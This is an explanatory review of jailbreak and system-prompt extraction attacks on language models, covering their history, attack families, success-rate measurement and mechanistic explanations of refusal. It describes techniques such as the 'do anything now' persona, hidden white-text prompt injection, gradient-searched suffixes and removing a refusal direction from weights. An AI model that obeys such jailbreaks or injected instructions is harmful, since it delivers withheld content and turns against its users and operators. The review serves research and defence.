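# Jailbreak and Prompt-Extraction Attacks on Aligned Language Models: Success Rates, Transfer and Defences

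## What jailbreaks and prompt extraction are

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content its safeguards are meant to withhold. Prompt extraction means getting a model to reveal its system prompt, the instructions an operator places before the conversation, or inferring those instructions from the model's answers. Companies that sell access to large language models treat jailbreaks as a security problem, chiefly because a model that can help a virologist or a security engineer could also help someone make a weapon or break into a network. Prompt extraction mostly worries businesses that build products on these models and write their own methods into the prompt. The two attacks share many techniques, but success at one does not establish success at the other, as Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage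 Attacks*.

### How a model comes to refuse

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, write the probability of a whole reply of H tokens, after an input of n tokens, as a product:

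$$p(x_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(x_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

Each factor depends on everything before it, including the part of the reply already generated. If the three tokens of a reply have conditional probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the whole reply has a probability of 0.36. The formula does not forbid any reply. A refusal is another possible continuation, so a developer who wants refusals has to make them probable.

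Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of internet text, including objectionable material. They then train it further on human preferences, and on feedback from other AI models, until it refuses certain kinds of request. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) report a mild example in which GPT-4 refused to answer when asked plainly what tools are needed to cut down a stop sign. This further training changes which replies are likely but leaves much of what the model learned earlier in place. Within a week of ChatGPT's release, the programmer Simon Willison argued on these grounds in *A new AI game* (2022) that nobody can teach a next-word predictor never to provide a list of crimes.

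Refusal training has since become much better than that argument might suggest. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model scores 0.998 out of 1 for safe replies to the most severe biology requests and 0.978 for not refusing harmless biology questions. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.989 on the harmless questions, so Astra's extra caution led to slightly more needless refusals. A high score on severe requests doesn't mean a model will resist jailbreaks. Sol scored 0.943 on those requests, yet it refused only 10.3% of a set of severe biology prompts that attacker models had written to jailbreak earlier GPT models, while Astra refused 98.2%. OpenAI notes that the set was bound to make older models look bad, but Sol's drop is still very large.

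An application typically joins the system prompt, the conversation so far, the user's new message, and any documents or tool results into one sequence of tokens for the model. The system prompt sets the model's role, safety policies, answer format and rules for using tools. Developers want the model to rank these instructions above anything the user writes, but the model has to learn this ranking. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) attributes successful attacks to models' failure to follow it perfectly. OpenAI reports that Astra followed the ranking in 99.99% of its automated tests, so the failure is rare for that model against those attacks.

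### The layers around a deployed model

Most people use a model through a company's website or programming interface, where refusal training is only the innermost layer of protection. OpenAI also runs safeguard classifiers, which are separate models or probes that screen prompts, replies or the model's internal signals and block harmful exchanges. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a similar arrangement for Claude.

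OpenAI also gives accounts that cross a risk threshold a deeper automated review, sometimes followed by human review. It may then apply stricter blocking to an account, remove its access to advanced biology or cybersecurity capabilities, suspend it or ban it. Firms that serve their own customers through OpenAI's interface can attach an identifier to each customer, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole firm.

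In a post on the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic adds access controls to the list. With these controls, whether a reply counts as a breach depends on which account requested it. Under OpenAI's programme for vetted cyber defenders, Astra completed 92% of test requests for proof-of-concept exploits (programs that show a software flaw can be exploited), compared with 2.4% without the programme.

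The case for layered safeguards rests partly on the hope that the layers fail on different occasions. OpenAI trained Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that a trick that beats one is less likely to beat the other. The case also assumes that serious harm takes many answers. OpenAI expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting, and Anthropic, in a plan for its own safeguards, assumes dozens of queries over weeks if not months. This assumption fits biology better than cybersecurity. In its Fable 5 post, Anthropic acknowledges that a single output, such as an unknown flaw in widely deployed software, can be severe enough to demand a response.

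Interpreting a test result also requires knowing which layers were active. OpenAI ran the jailbreak test described above on the model alone, with its production classifiers off, and says the result measures one layer. The attack success rate from such a test, meaning the share of requests on which the attack works, will usually be higher than the same attack's rate against the full product.

### Jailbreaks, universal jailbreaks and extraction

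Definitions of a jailbreak differ slightly. OpenAI's system card defines jailbreaks as adversarial prompts for getting round refusal training, while *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's filters, defines them as prompting strategies for getting round safeguards in general. If a prompt gets the model to answer but a classifier blocks the reply, the jailbreak has worked under OpenAI's definition but failed under the broader one. The broader definition is better for anyone concerned with what reaches the user.

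Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, put the idea formally. Take a harmful request, $P_{harm}$, that an aligned model $M_a$ would normally refuse. The attacker rewrites it with some transformation $T$ and submits the result:

$$P_j = T(P_{harm}), \qquad R = M_a(P_j)$$

The jailbreak succeeds if $Judge(R, P_{harm})$ is true, where the judge is the person, word list or other model used to decide whether a response counts. The judge compares the response $R$ with the original request $P_{harm}$ because the rewritten request may look nothing like the original.

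In *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*, Metz (2023) reports a harmless example from Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Riedl asked ChatGPT which team would win the American college basketball tournament, and it refused to predict. He then used a jailbreak prompt to get it to name Gonzaga, which did not win. Wei and colleagues would still have scored this as a success, because they counted any on-topic reply, whether or not it was accurate.

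A universal jailbreak is one jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain. If Riedl's wording had produced a forecast for nearly any match in any sport, it would have been universal for sports forecasts. In its safeguards plan, Anthropic is most concerned with jailbreaks that meet a higher bar by producing detailed, accurate and comprehensive information on the majority of questions in a domain. OpenAI thinks any model built on deep learning will probably have some universal jailbreaks, and aims to make finding one slow and laborious. Universality is different from transfer, which is the success on one model of an attack developed on another. An attack may have either property without the other.

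Prompt extraction means recovering a model's hidden prompt, either by getting the model to recite it or by inferring it from the model's answers. Suppose a supermarket's recipe assistant has a system prompt that includes an instruction to recommend the shop's own pasta. One customer might get the assistant to recite that instruction, while another might ask for forty recipes, notice the same pasta in every one and work out the rule. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) draws roughly this distinction between prompt stealing and prompt reconstruction. It formally defines the attacker's goal as finding a prompt as close as possible to the hidden one, on condition that the model gives similar answers under both. An attacker can compare the answers, but measuring closeness requires the original prompt, so extraction experiments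 normally use prompts the researchers know. Nayan and colleagues count a leak whether the recovered text is verbatim, nearly verbatim or only equivalent in meaning, and whether it took one query or several.

How much a leak matters depends on what the prompt contains. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* lists secrets, policies and details of connected tools among the things a prompt may reveal. Anthropic, by contrast, does not try to stop Claude from revealing its system prompt, and publishes the text.

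Prompt injection here means that a third party hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows them while working for its user. Retraining an open model to remove its refusals changes its weights, whereas a jailbreak changes only the input.

### What the attacker can see, and what the attacks look like

A white-box attacker has the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and can calculate how a change in the input would affect the probability of any reply. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) associates black-box attacks with commercial services such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and white-box attacks with downloadable models such as Llama and Gemma. Its threat model assumes that filters before and after the model can help in both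 cases. This is true when a company hosts the open model, but someone running a private copy can leave the filters out, so that refusal training is the only remaining defence.

White-box access also makes retraining possible. *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (2026) treats retraining as a distinct category of white-box attack. Xu and colleagues exclude it because they want to measure weaknesses in the model's own behaviour.

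"Grey-box" covers several levels of access in between. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) uses the term for attackers who can see some internal signals, such as token probabilities, but not the weights. OpenAI uses it for outside testers who learn which stage of the safeguards blocked them. OpenAI's own staff see more, including the model's chain of thought (the reasoning text it generates before answering) and the internal safeguard policies. A jailbreak they find is a real weakness, though an outsider might need far longer to find it.

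The attacks fall into two broad families. In one, a program uses optimisation to find a string of tokens that, when added to a request, makes the model more likely to comply. The string often looks like gibberish. Zou and colleagues explain that such searches were hard to get working on text because a program can change a pixel slightly but has to replace a token entirely. The usual methods need the weights of some model, though not necessarily the one under attack.

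The other family consists of prompts in ordinary language. They may assign the model a character, wrap the request in a story, argue for it, or work up to it over many turns of conversation. People wrote the early ones by hand, but researchers now also use language models to write and revise them. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) puts these machine-written prompts in a separate category from fixed templates. The two families overlap somewhat, since a model that keeps revising a prompt until it works is also optimising. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, 23 of 34 published attacks work on whole prompts rather than individual tokens, and most of these need only the public interface.

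### From shared prompts to systematic papers

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by the end of that day users had found several ways past its refusals, according to *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*. On 4 December Willison described a game in which the player asks the model for ideas for crimes, receives a polite refusal and then tries to persuade it to answer, for example by claiming to be writing a novel. He had already seen people call this "jailbreaking", a word that Metz traces to bypassing the restrictions on iPhones.

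Later that month a Reddit user, walkerspider, shared what became the best-known early example. Kotaku reported that the prompt told ChatGPT to play a character named DAN, short for "do anything now", who could not refuse. Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* called role play the key to getting past the filters. Early in 2023 Alex Albert, a computer science student at the University of Washington, started a website called Jailbreak Chat, where visitors posted prompts and voted on how well they worked.

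These prompts became less effective over time. One popular persona from the site worked only occasionally on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI told Metz that it encouraged people to probe its models but would warn, suspend or ban users who kept submitting prompts that broke its policies.

Riedl tried a prompt injection by adding white text, invisible to a casual visitor, to his own web page. A day or two later, Microsoft's Bing chat listed Roko's Basilisk, an imaginary evil AI, among his friends. Willison had suspected from the start that jailbreaking and prompt injection were different. Willison (2024) was still complaining that people mixed them up, and usage has not settled since. In its 2026 system card, for example, OpenAI calls a user's attempt to override the operator "direct" prompt injection.

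Two papers from July 2023 were among the first to study jailbreaks systematically. Wei and colleagues built attacks from an explanation of why safety training fails. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 on 32 requests drawn from the developers' safety testing and 317 more generated by GPT-4. Their attacks succeeded on over 96% of the requests, including all 32 from the developers. Zou and colleagues automated the search for attacks. They optimised a string on small open models and found that it also worked, to very different degrees, on the public versions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. Research on prompt extraction developed over the same period. Nayan and colleagues trace it from Perez and Ribeiro, who treated prompt leaking as one possible aim of prompt injection, to Zhang and colleagues, who systematically measured whether a model's outputs reveal its prompt.

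### Kinds of evidence

A theoretical argument can establish that a weakness must exist under certain assumptions, but usually not how often people will encounter it. A controlled experiment yields a success rate for the models, requests and number of attempts that the researchers chose. A bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders for successful attacks, shows what motivated people can find in a limited time. An unclaimed prize is weaker evidence than a successful attack, because someone with more time might still succeed. Independent testers have no product to sell and can examine the publicly available version of a model, though often on a small budget. Case reports of misuse or leaks establish that an attack happened outside the laboratory, but not how often attacks succeed, because nobody counts the failed attempts.

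## How success is measured and why rates differ

For n requests with up to K attempts at each, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the attack success rate (ASR) as

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{J,K} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, t \le K : J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\right]$$

Here $q_i$ is a request, $y_{it}$ is the model's response on attempt t, and J is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The term in the sum equals 1 if at least one attempt at that request succeeded, so the ASR counts requests, not responses. If a researcher sends 50 requests 20 times each, and ten of the requests succeed once each, only 1% of the responses succeeded but the ASR is 20%.

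### Attempts, judges and sampling settings

The number of attempts can change the rate enormously. If every attempt at a request has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of working, the same attack has an attack success rate (ASR) of 1% with one attempt, about 60% with 90 attempts (1 − 0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 0.595) and about 98% with 400. Real requests also differ in difficulty. If half of them can never succeed and the other half succeed on 2% of attempts, the average chance per attempt is still 1%, but 90 attempts give an ASR of only about 42%. The formula doesn't fit attacks that learn from each refusal, because their attempts aren't independent.

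A judge's mistakes add up in the same way. Suppose an attack fails every time, the attacker collects 50 responses to each request, and the judge wrongly passes 2% of them. The judge will then report at least one success on about 64% of the requests (1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.636). Nguyen and colleagues calculate 39.5% for a 1% error rate over 50 responses. Both figures assume independent mistakes. A real judge probably repeats the same mistake on similar responses, which would lower both percentages. Even so, a judge that seems accurate on single responses may be useless for picking the best of 50.

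Sampling settings control how the software picks each token from the model's probabilities. The main setting is temperature. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so repeating a request normally gives the same reply. Higher temperatures make it pick less probable tokens more often. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under 49 different settings, on two sizes of the open model Llama 2. The ASR for single responses stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. When a request counted as a success if any of its 49 responses succeeded, the ASR rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made success less likely on many requests, but on others they raised the chance from almost zero to a small one, which made at least one success in 49 attempts more likely.

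One sampled reply is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, object to yes/no scoring for this reason. They fixed different opening tokens for a reply, sampled many continuations of each, and found risky continuations even when the original reply looked safe. Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, found that about three responses per request revealed most of the failures they could observe. But they sampled at most five responses per request and used small models and rule-based judges.

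### Eight attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight published attacks on three small open models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B. They used 50 requests from AdvBench, the set that Zou and colleagues released with their 2023 attack, and scored the results with three judges. The first, keyword matching, counts an attack as successful if the response contains none of a list of refusal phrases. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences between answers. The third is a larger model, Qwen3-30B, which follows a written rubric and checks whether the response is specific and convincing. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent, averaged over the three target models.

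| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Rubric judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| Refinement by an attacker model (PAIR) | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| Rewriting by the target model | 88.0 | 15.3 | 22.7 |
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Gradient search (GCG) | 66.0 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| Genetic search (AutoDAN) | 63.3 | 6.7 | 36.7 |
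| Persuasion | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| Example dialogues | 14.0 | 1.3 | 15.3 |
| No attack | 12.7 | 1.3 | 8.0 |

Translation into low-resource languages (those with little training text, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic) came first under two judges and last under the third. Much of the gap comes from responses that neither refuse the request nor help with it. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts these as successes because they contain no refusal phrase.

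The rubric judge was sometimes more lenient than the others. It counted 37.3% of the nested-fiction cases as successful, while the classifier counted none. On Vicuna it also passed more persuasion attacks than keyword matching did (100% against 92%), probably because some replies used a phrase from the refusal list and then answered anyway. Persuasion ranked first under this judge, but that result needs some caution because the judge model, Qwen3-30B, also wrote the persuasive prompts. Nobody had checked this judge against human labels for the study, and the researchers ran the full experiment only once. The results therefore don't reliably show which attack is best, though they are good evidence that the choice of judge can change the ranking.

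Changing the query budget also reversed a ranking. On Vicuna, under the rubric judge, rewriting scored 64% and nested fiction 32%. Rewriting could use up to 25 responses per request, across five separate searches, while nested fiction could use only one response. When the researchers allowed each attack up to five responses, nested fiction rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. Rewriting also went from five searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

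In another experiment, they sent Llama 2-7B the 50 requests unchanged, 100 times each, at the default temperature of the software they used. With one response per request, none of the three judges had found any successes. With 100, the success rate was 100% according to keyword matching, 80% according to the classifier and 50% according to the rubric judge. An informal reading by hand put it at about 42%. If every request were equally vulnerable, a chance of roughly 0.5% per response would produce that 42%. Some of the replies that the judges counted as successes were incoherent text containing a few words from the request, so the 100% mostly reflects how keyword matching works. The 42% is harder to dismiss, though it rests on one person's judgement. It suggests that this model's refusal training made harmful answers rare but did not rule them out.

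### Attempts at a common standard

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) had tried to standardise scoring two years earlier with *HarmBench*. They found that earlier papers had used at least nine evaluation set-ups, and that changing only the length of the responses could move the ASR by up to 30% under phrase-matching judges. They fixed the length, supplied 510 harmful behaviours, and trained a classifier to serve as a common judge, then compared 18 attacks on 33 models. HarmBench always takes the model's most probable token, which makes its results repeatable but misses failures that only appear when someone asks again. JailbreakBench, from the same year, is a smaller shared set of 100 behaviours in ten categories.

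Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, thought that many of the requests in use were poor. In AdvBench, for example, 24 of the 520 requests ask for bomb-making instructions. Their own benchmark has 313 requests that the major models refuse and whose answers a person can check. It scores each response as

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

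where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A reply that doesn't refuse, with ratings of 0.75 for specific and 0.25 for convincing, scores 0.5. A refusal scores zero, and so does a reply that is neither specific nor convincing.

The StrongREJECT paper compared the judges with human ratings of 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching scored responses 0.48 too high on average, while HarmBench's classifier and the StrongREJECT rubric were both about 0.01 too high. Keyword matching also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order; its correlation with the human ranking was −0.39. The researchers had earlier tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating prompts into Scots Gaelic, and got mostly vacuous or incoherent replies. Nguyen and colleagues' translation results are consistent with this.

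HarmBench and StrongREJECT define success differently. HarmBench counts a model's clear attempt at the harmful task as a success, even if, say, the resulting code doesn't work, in order to test safeguards separately from ability. StrongREJECT is meant to measure what an attacker would gain. HarmBench's definition is better for testing refusal training, and StrongREJECT's is better for estimating misuse.

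Some judges undercount successful attacks. *Evolving Security in LLMs* (Wei, Shang and Bai, 2026) checked eight judges against 2,000 human-labelled responses. OpenAI's moderation filter was right 98% of the time when it flagged a response, but it caught only 23% of the harmful ones. A researcher who relied on it would report an ASR that was far too low. Language models acting as judges were 92% to 94% accurate.

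*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter standard, counting a jailbreak as successful only if the response completely answers the original request. Its several model agents split a response into pieces, discard the story or disclaimers that came with the jailbreak, and judge only what bears on the original request. JailMeter agreed with human labels on 97.27% of 330 responses, compared with between 29% and 81% for eight earlier judges. This comparison somewhat favours JailMeter. The test set leaves out plain refusals, and most of the remaining responses were failures, so a judge that always answered "failed" would score about 78%. The human labels also follow JailMeter's definition of success, which the other judges don't share. StrongREJECT's rubric was almost unbiased on its own test but caught only 26% of the successes here, so a judge's accuracy on one collection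 of responses may not carry over to another.

### When two rates can be compared

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, two success rates can be meaningfully compared only if both estimate quantities worth comparing and do so accurately.

They give an example in which the first condition fails. An earlier paper reported success rates on Llama 2 of 89% for its own method and 31% for gradient search. The 89% came from the best of 392 responses to each request, and the 31% from a single response. If each response had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time, so the number of tries alone could explain the gap.

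They also tested repetition alone by sending 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a high temperature, and got an ASR of 83%. In a large comparison that used the same requests and about 50 attempts, the best of 17 jailbreaks had scored 88%, under a different judge. The 83% probably overstates the danger, because some of the 160 requests are hardly harmful. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly asks for something that OpenAI's policy forbids. But the same weakness inflates the 88%, so the jailbreak's advantage still looks small.

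Judges can break the second condition even when their overall accuracy is the same for both systems. If α is the true success rate, the expected ASR from single responses is

$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly passes. Take two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. If it catches 76% of successes and passes 16% of failures on one system, it reports 46%. If the figures for the other system are 90% and 30%, it reports 60%. A reader would conclude that one system is safer, but the only difference is in the judge's errors.

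Attacks given the same number of attempts can require different amounts of computation. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures effort by counting the arithmetic operations an attack needs to succeed on 50% of requests. On a model without refusal training, all three attacks tested reached 100% success within ten attempts, but gradient search needed 6.4 times as much computation as a set of fixed templates to reach 50%.

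They also compared the 0.5-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5. The templates' ASR fell only from 99% to 94% on the larger model, while the computation needed to reach 50% ASR rose by a factor of 2.8. For gradient search, it rose by a factor of 20. Much of this last increase comes from running a model about 15 times larger, so it overstates how much harder the larger model is to break. Computation is most informative about attackers who run the model themselves. Converting it into dollars also requires hardware or contract prices, and the measure treats every success as equally severe.

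### The jailbreak tax

An attack can get past a refusal and still produce a worse answer than the model could have given. Souly and colleagues found early signs of this when they applied 37 jailbreaks to harmless exam questions and to forbidden requests sent to a model without refusal training. The jailbreaks that were best at avoiding refusals elsewhere tended to lower answer quality.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave the loss its name and found a way to measure it exactly. They made models refuse harmless maths and biology questions, jailbroke them, and marked the answers. The tax is the fraction of the original accuracy that disappears:

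$$\mathrm{JTax} = \frac{\mathrm{BaseUtil} - \mathrm{JailUtil}}{\mathrm{BaseUtil}}$$

BaseUtil is the accuracy of the original model, and JailUtil is the accuracy on questions where the jailbreak got an answer. Llama 3.1 70B normally solves about 94% of a set of school maths problems. Of the eight attacks, the one that reduced accuracy most uses another model to keep rewriting the prompt. Its tax was 91%, which leaves roughly 8% correct. Some other attacks barely reduced accuracy. The researchers found no clear link between an attack's success rate and its tax, so readers can't judge the quality of the answers from the ASR alone. Claude 3.5 Haiku was tested with its own safety training on maths problems reworded to sound sinister, and its accuracy fell by up to 26%.

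They also found that jailbreaks reduced accuracy about as much in larger Llama models as in smaller ones. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a newer paper from Anthropic, found smaller losses in more capable models. It tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of multiple-choice science questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning at maximum length, lost 7.7%. Weaker models often failed to decode questions that the jailbreak had disguised. Losses were larger on questions that needed reasoning, at 21.8% on the most demanding set compared with 12.0% on one that mainly tests recall.

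The results may disagree because the models differ, since even the largest Llama 3.1 is much weaker than Opus 4.6. The methods also differ. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might. Their result is the better guide to current models, at least on short questions. In a preliminary test on a longer task, where the model acts as an agent, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% on average. The researchers still advise developers not to rely on poor answers as a safeguard.

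### Checking a reported rate

- Find out what counted as a success. It may be any reply without a refusal, an attempt at the task, or a complete and correct answer.
- Look for the number of attempts per request, and whether one success was enough.
- Compare the rate with what unmodified requests score under the same settings and with the same number of attempts.
- See whether anyone checked the judge against human labels for that attack and that model. If the attacker picked the best of many responses, the check should cover the picking as well.
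- Read some of the requests. They should be harmful and distinct, and there should be enough of them. With only 50, chance alone can move a rate by up to about 14 percentage points either way.
- Note the exact model, its temperature, and which layers of protection were active.

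## Theory: why refusals can be bypassed

### Competing objectives and uneven coverage

Wei and colleagues based their 2023 attacks on two explanations of why refusals can be bypassed. The first is competing objectives. A model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make the third objective conflict with the other two. For example, an attacker may add a harmless-looking instruction about how to word the reply. The model tends to comply because training penalises it for refusing harmless instructions, and once the reply opens agreeably, a refusal is unlikely to follow.

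They checked this by changing one detail at a time. Asking GPT-4 to open its reply agreeably worked on 7 of 32 requests (22%), while asking it to open with a plain greeting worked on 2 (6%), a difference of only five requests. There is better evidence for rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal, which worked on 25% of requests, while the same rules reversed worked on none.

The second explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to process a request in a form that it was never trained to refuse. When the researchers disguised requests with a standard text encoding, the attack worked on 34% of them with GPT-4 but only 3% with GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 was more vulnerable because it could decode the requests, which GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to do.

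Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not solve either problem, because competing objectives come from what the training rewards and safety training must cover every new ability. They concluded that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect. But they had no access to the internals of GPT-4 or Claude, and they called their confirmation of the two explanations indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the explanations as a prominent hypothesis about a problem that is not well enough understood.

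Later results fit the idea of uneven coverage. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* kept each attack fixed and changed only the system prompt, using ordinary personality descriptions. One attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B rose from 2% to 58%, while another's on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% to 2%. Without an attack, the models refused every harmful request under every system prompt. GPT-6 Astra's resistance to jailbreaks written for earlier models suggests that developers can extend the coverage, but it is weaker evidence about kinds of attack that nobody has yet trained against.

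### The first few words of a reply

Researchers can test such explanations more directly on open models. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base versions, which had no safety training. They took harmful answers and measured, at each position k, how much the two versions' predictions for the next token differed:

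$$D_k = \sum_{v} p_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\log \frac{p_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here x is the request, $y_{<k}$ is the answer so far, and v runs over the vocabulary. The measure is zero when the two models' predictions are identical. With only two possible tokens, it would be about 1.76 if the aligned model gave them probabilities of 90% and 10% and the base model gave them 10% and 90%. Qi and colleagues found large values for the first few tokens and much smaller ones after that. Once a harmful answer was under way, safety training had little effect on the tokens that followed.

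The first words of a response also made a large difference in models without safety training. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 requests. When the researchers supplied the first words of a refusal, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. When they started the aligned models' responses with the beginning of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%.

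Qi and colleagues attribute this shallowness to the training data. People rarely write example replies that start to help and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning, so it is rarely trained to recover from one. This would also help explain why sampling many replies can bypass refusals, since a single unusual opening may be enough.

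More recent work suggests that the problem is partly fixable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that changing the order of training made models suppress unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100 of a reply, on average across three models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models' internal signals still distinguish harmful text deep into an answer, and more clearly as the answer gets longer. The signal is strongest when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. So a model may have the information it needs to refuse even while it continues to answer.

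### A direction for refusal

At each layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its activations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues averaged these numbers over harmful instructions and over harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of possible activations, much as north-east is a direction on a map.

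They did this for 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Erasing the direction from a model's activations mostly stopped it from refusing harmful instructions and hardly changed its scores on general knowledge and maths tests. Adding the direction made the model refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

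Removing the direction did not always eliminate refusals. On the HarmBench requests, Llama-2 7B with the direction removed had an attack success rate of 79.9% without its default system prompt, but only 22.6% with it. For Qwen 7B, the system prompt made little difference.

Arditi and colleagues also studied how one optimised string of gibberish defeats refusal. Adding it to harmful instructions lowered the refusal signal to roughly the level for harmless ones, while random strings of the same length left it high. The parts of the model that contribute most to the signal shifted their attention from the instruction to the string. The researchers tested only one string on one 1.8-billion-parameter model, and they warn that their findings may not carry over to proprietary models. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness* has since found that a model's position along a similar axis strongly predicts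 whether a jailbreak will succeed.

Other researchers dispute that there is only one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging and found cones of directions that control refusal, as well as several directions that work independently of one another. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 categories, including requests that are unsafe, impossible or too vague to answer. Many of these directions differed considerably, but strengthening any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in much the same way. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. Removing the safety direction left about 30% to 50% of refusals in the categories unrelated to safety.

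Arditi and colleagues also acknowledge that the direction might represent harm or danger instead of refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), Jiachen Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated harm from refusal experimentally and found that a model may still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal. The term "single direction" therefore describes well how easily someone with the weights can switch refusal off, but it doesn't fully explain how refusal works.

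### Different attacks, different mechanisms

Detectors trained on some kinds of jailbreak often fail on others, which suggests that jailbreaks don't all work by suppressing one signal. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) used 10,800 attempts from 35 attack methods to train and test probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict whether an attempt would succeed. On kinds of attack included in training, the probes were at least 70% accurate for all five open models and over 80% for three. On a kind left out of training, accuracy was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing.

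Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different internal features. Their evidence supports this but is not conclusive, because a probe may learn a quirk of its training attacks and miss a feature that all the attacks share. Different attacks could also begin differently but eventually weaken the same refusal signal, which would reconcile these results with those of Arditi and colleagues.

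Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MechAudit-40*, found more transfer between kinds of attack. They recorded activations in five open models under 40 kinds of attack, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and tampering with training. Their detector caught 81.1% of attacks of unfamiliar kinds and wrongly flagged 0.70% of harmless inputs. But it detects whether an attack is taking place, whereas Kirch and colleagues were predicting whether one would succeed. Attacks may produce recognisably abnormal activations and still succeed for different reasons. Nobody in the experiments was trying to evade the detector, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

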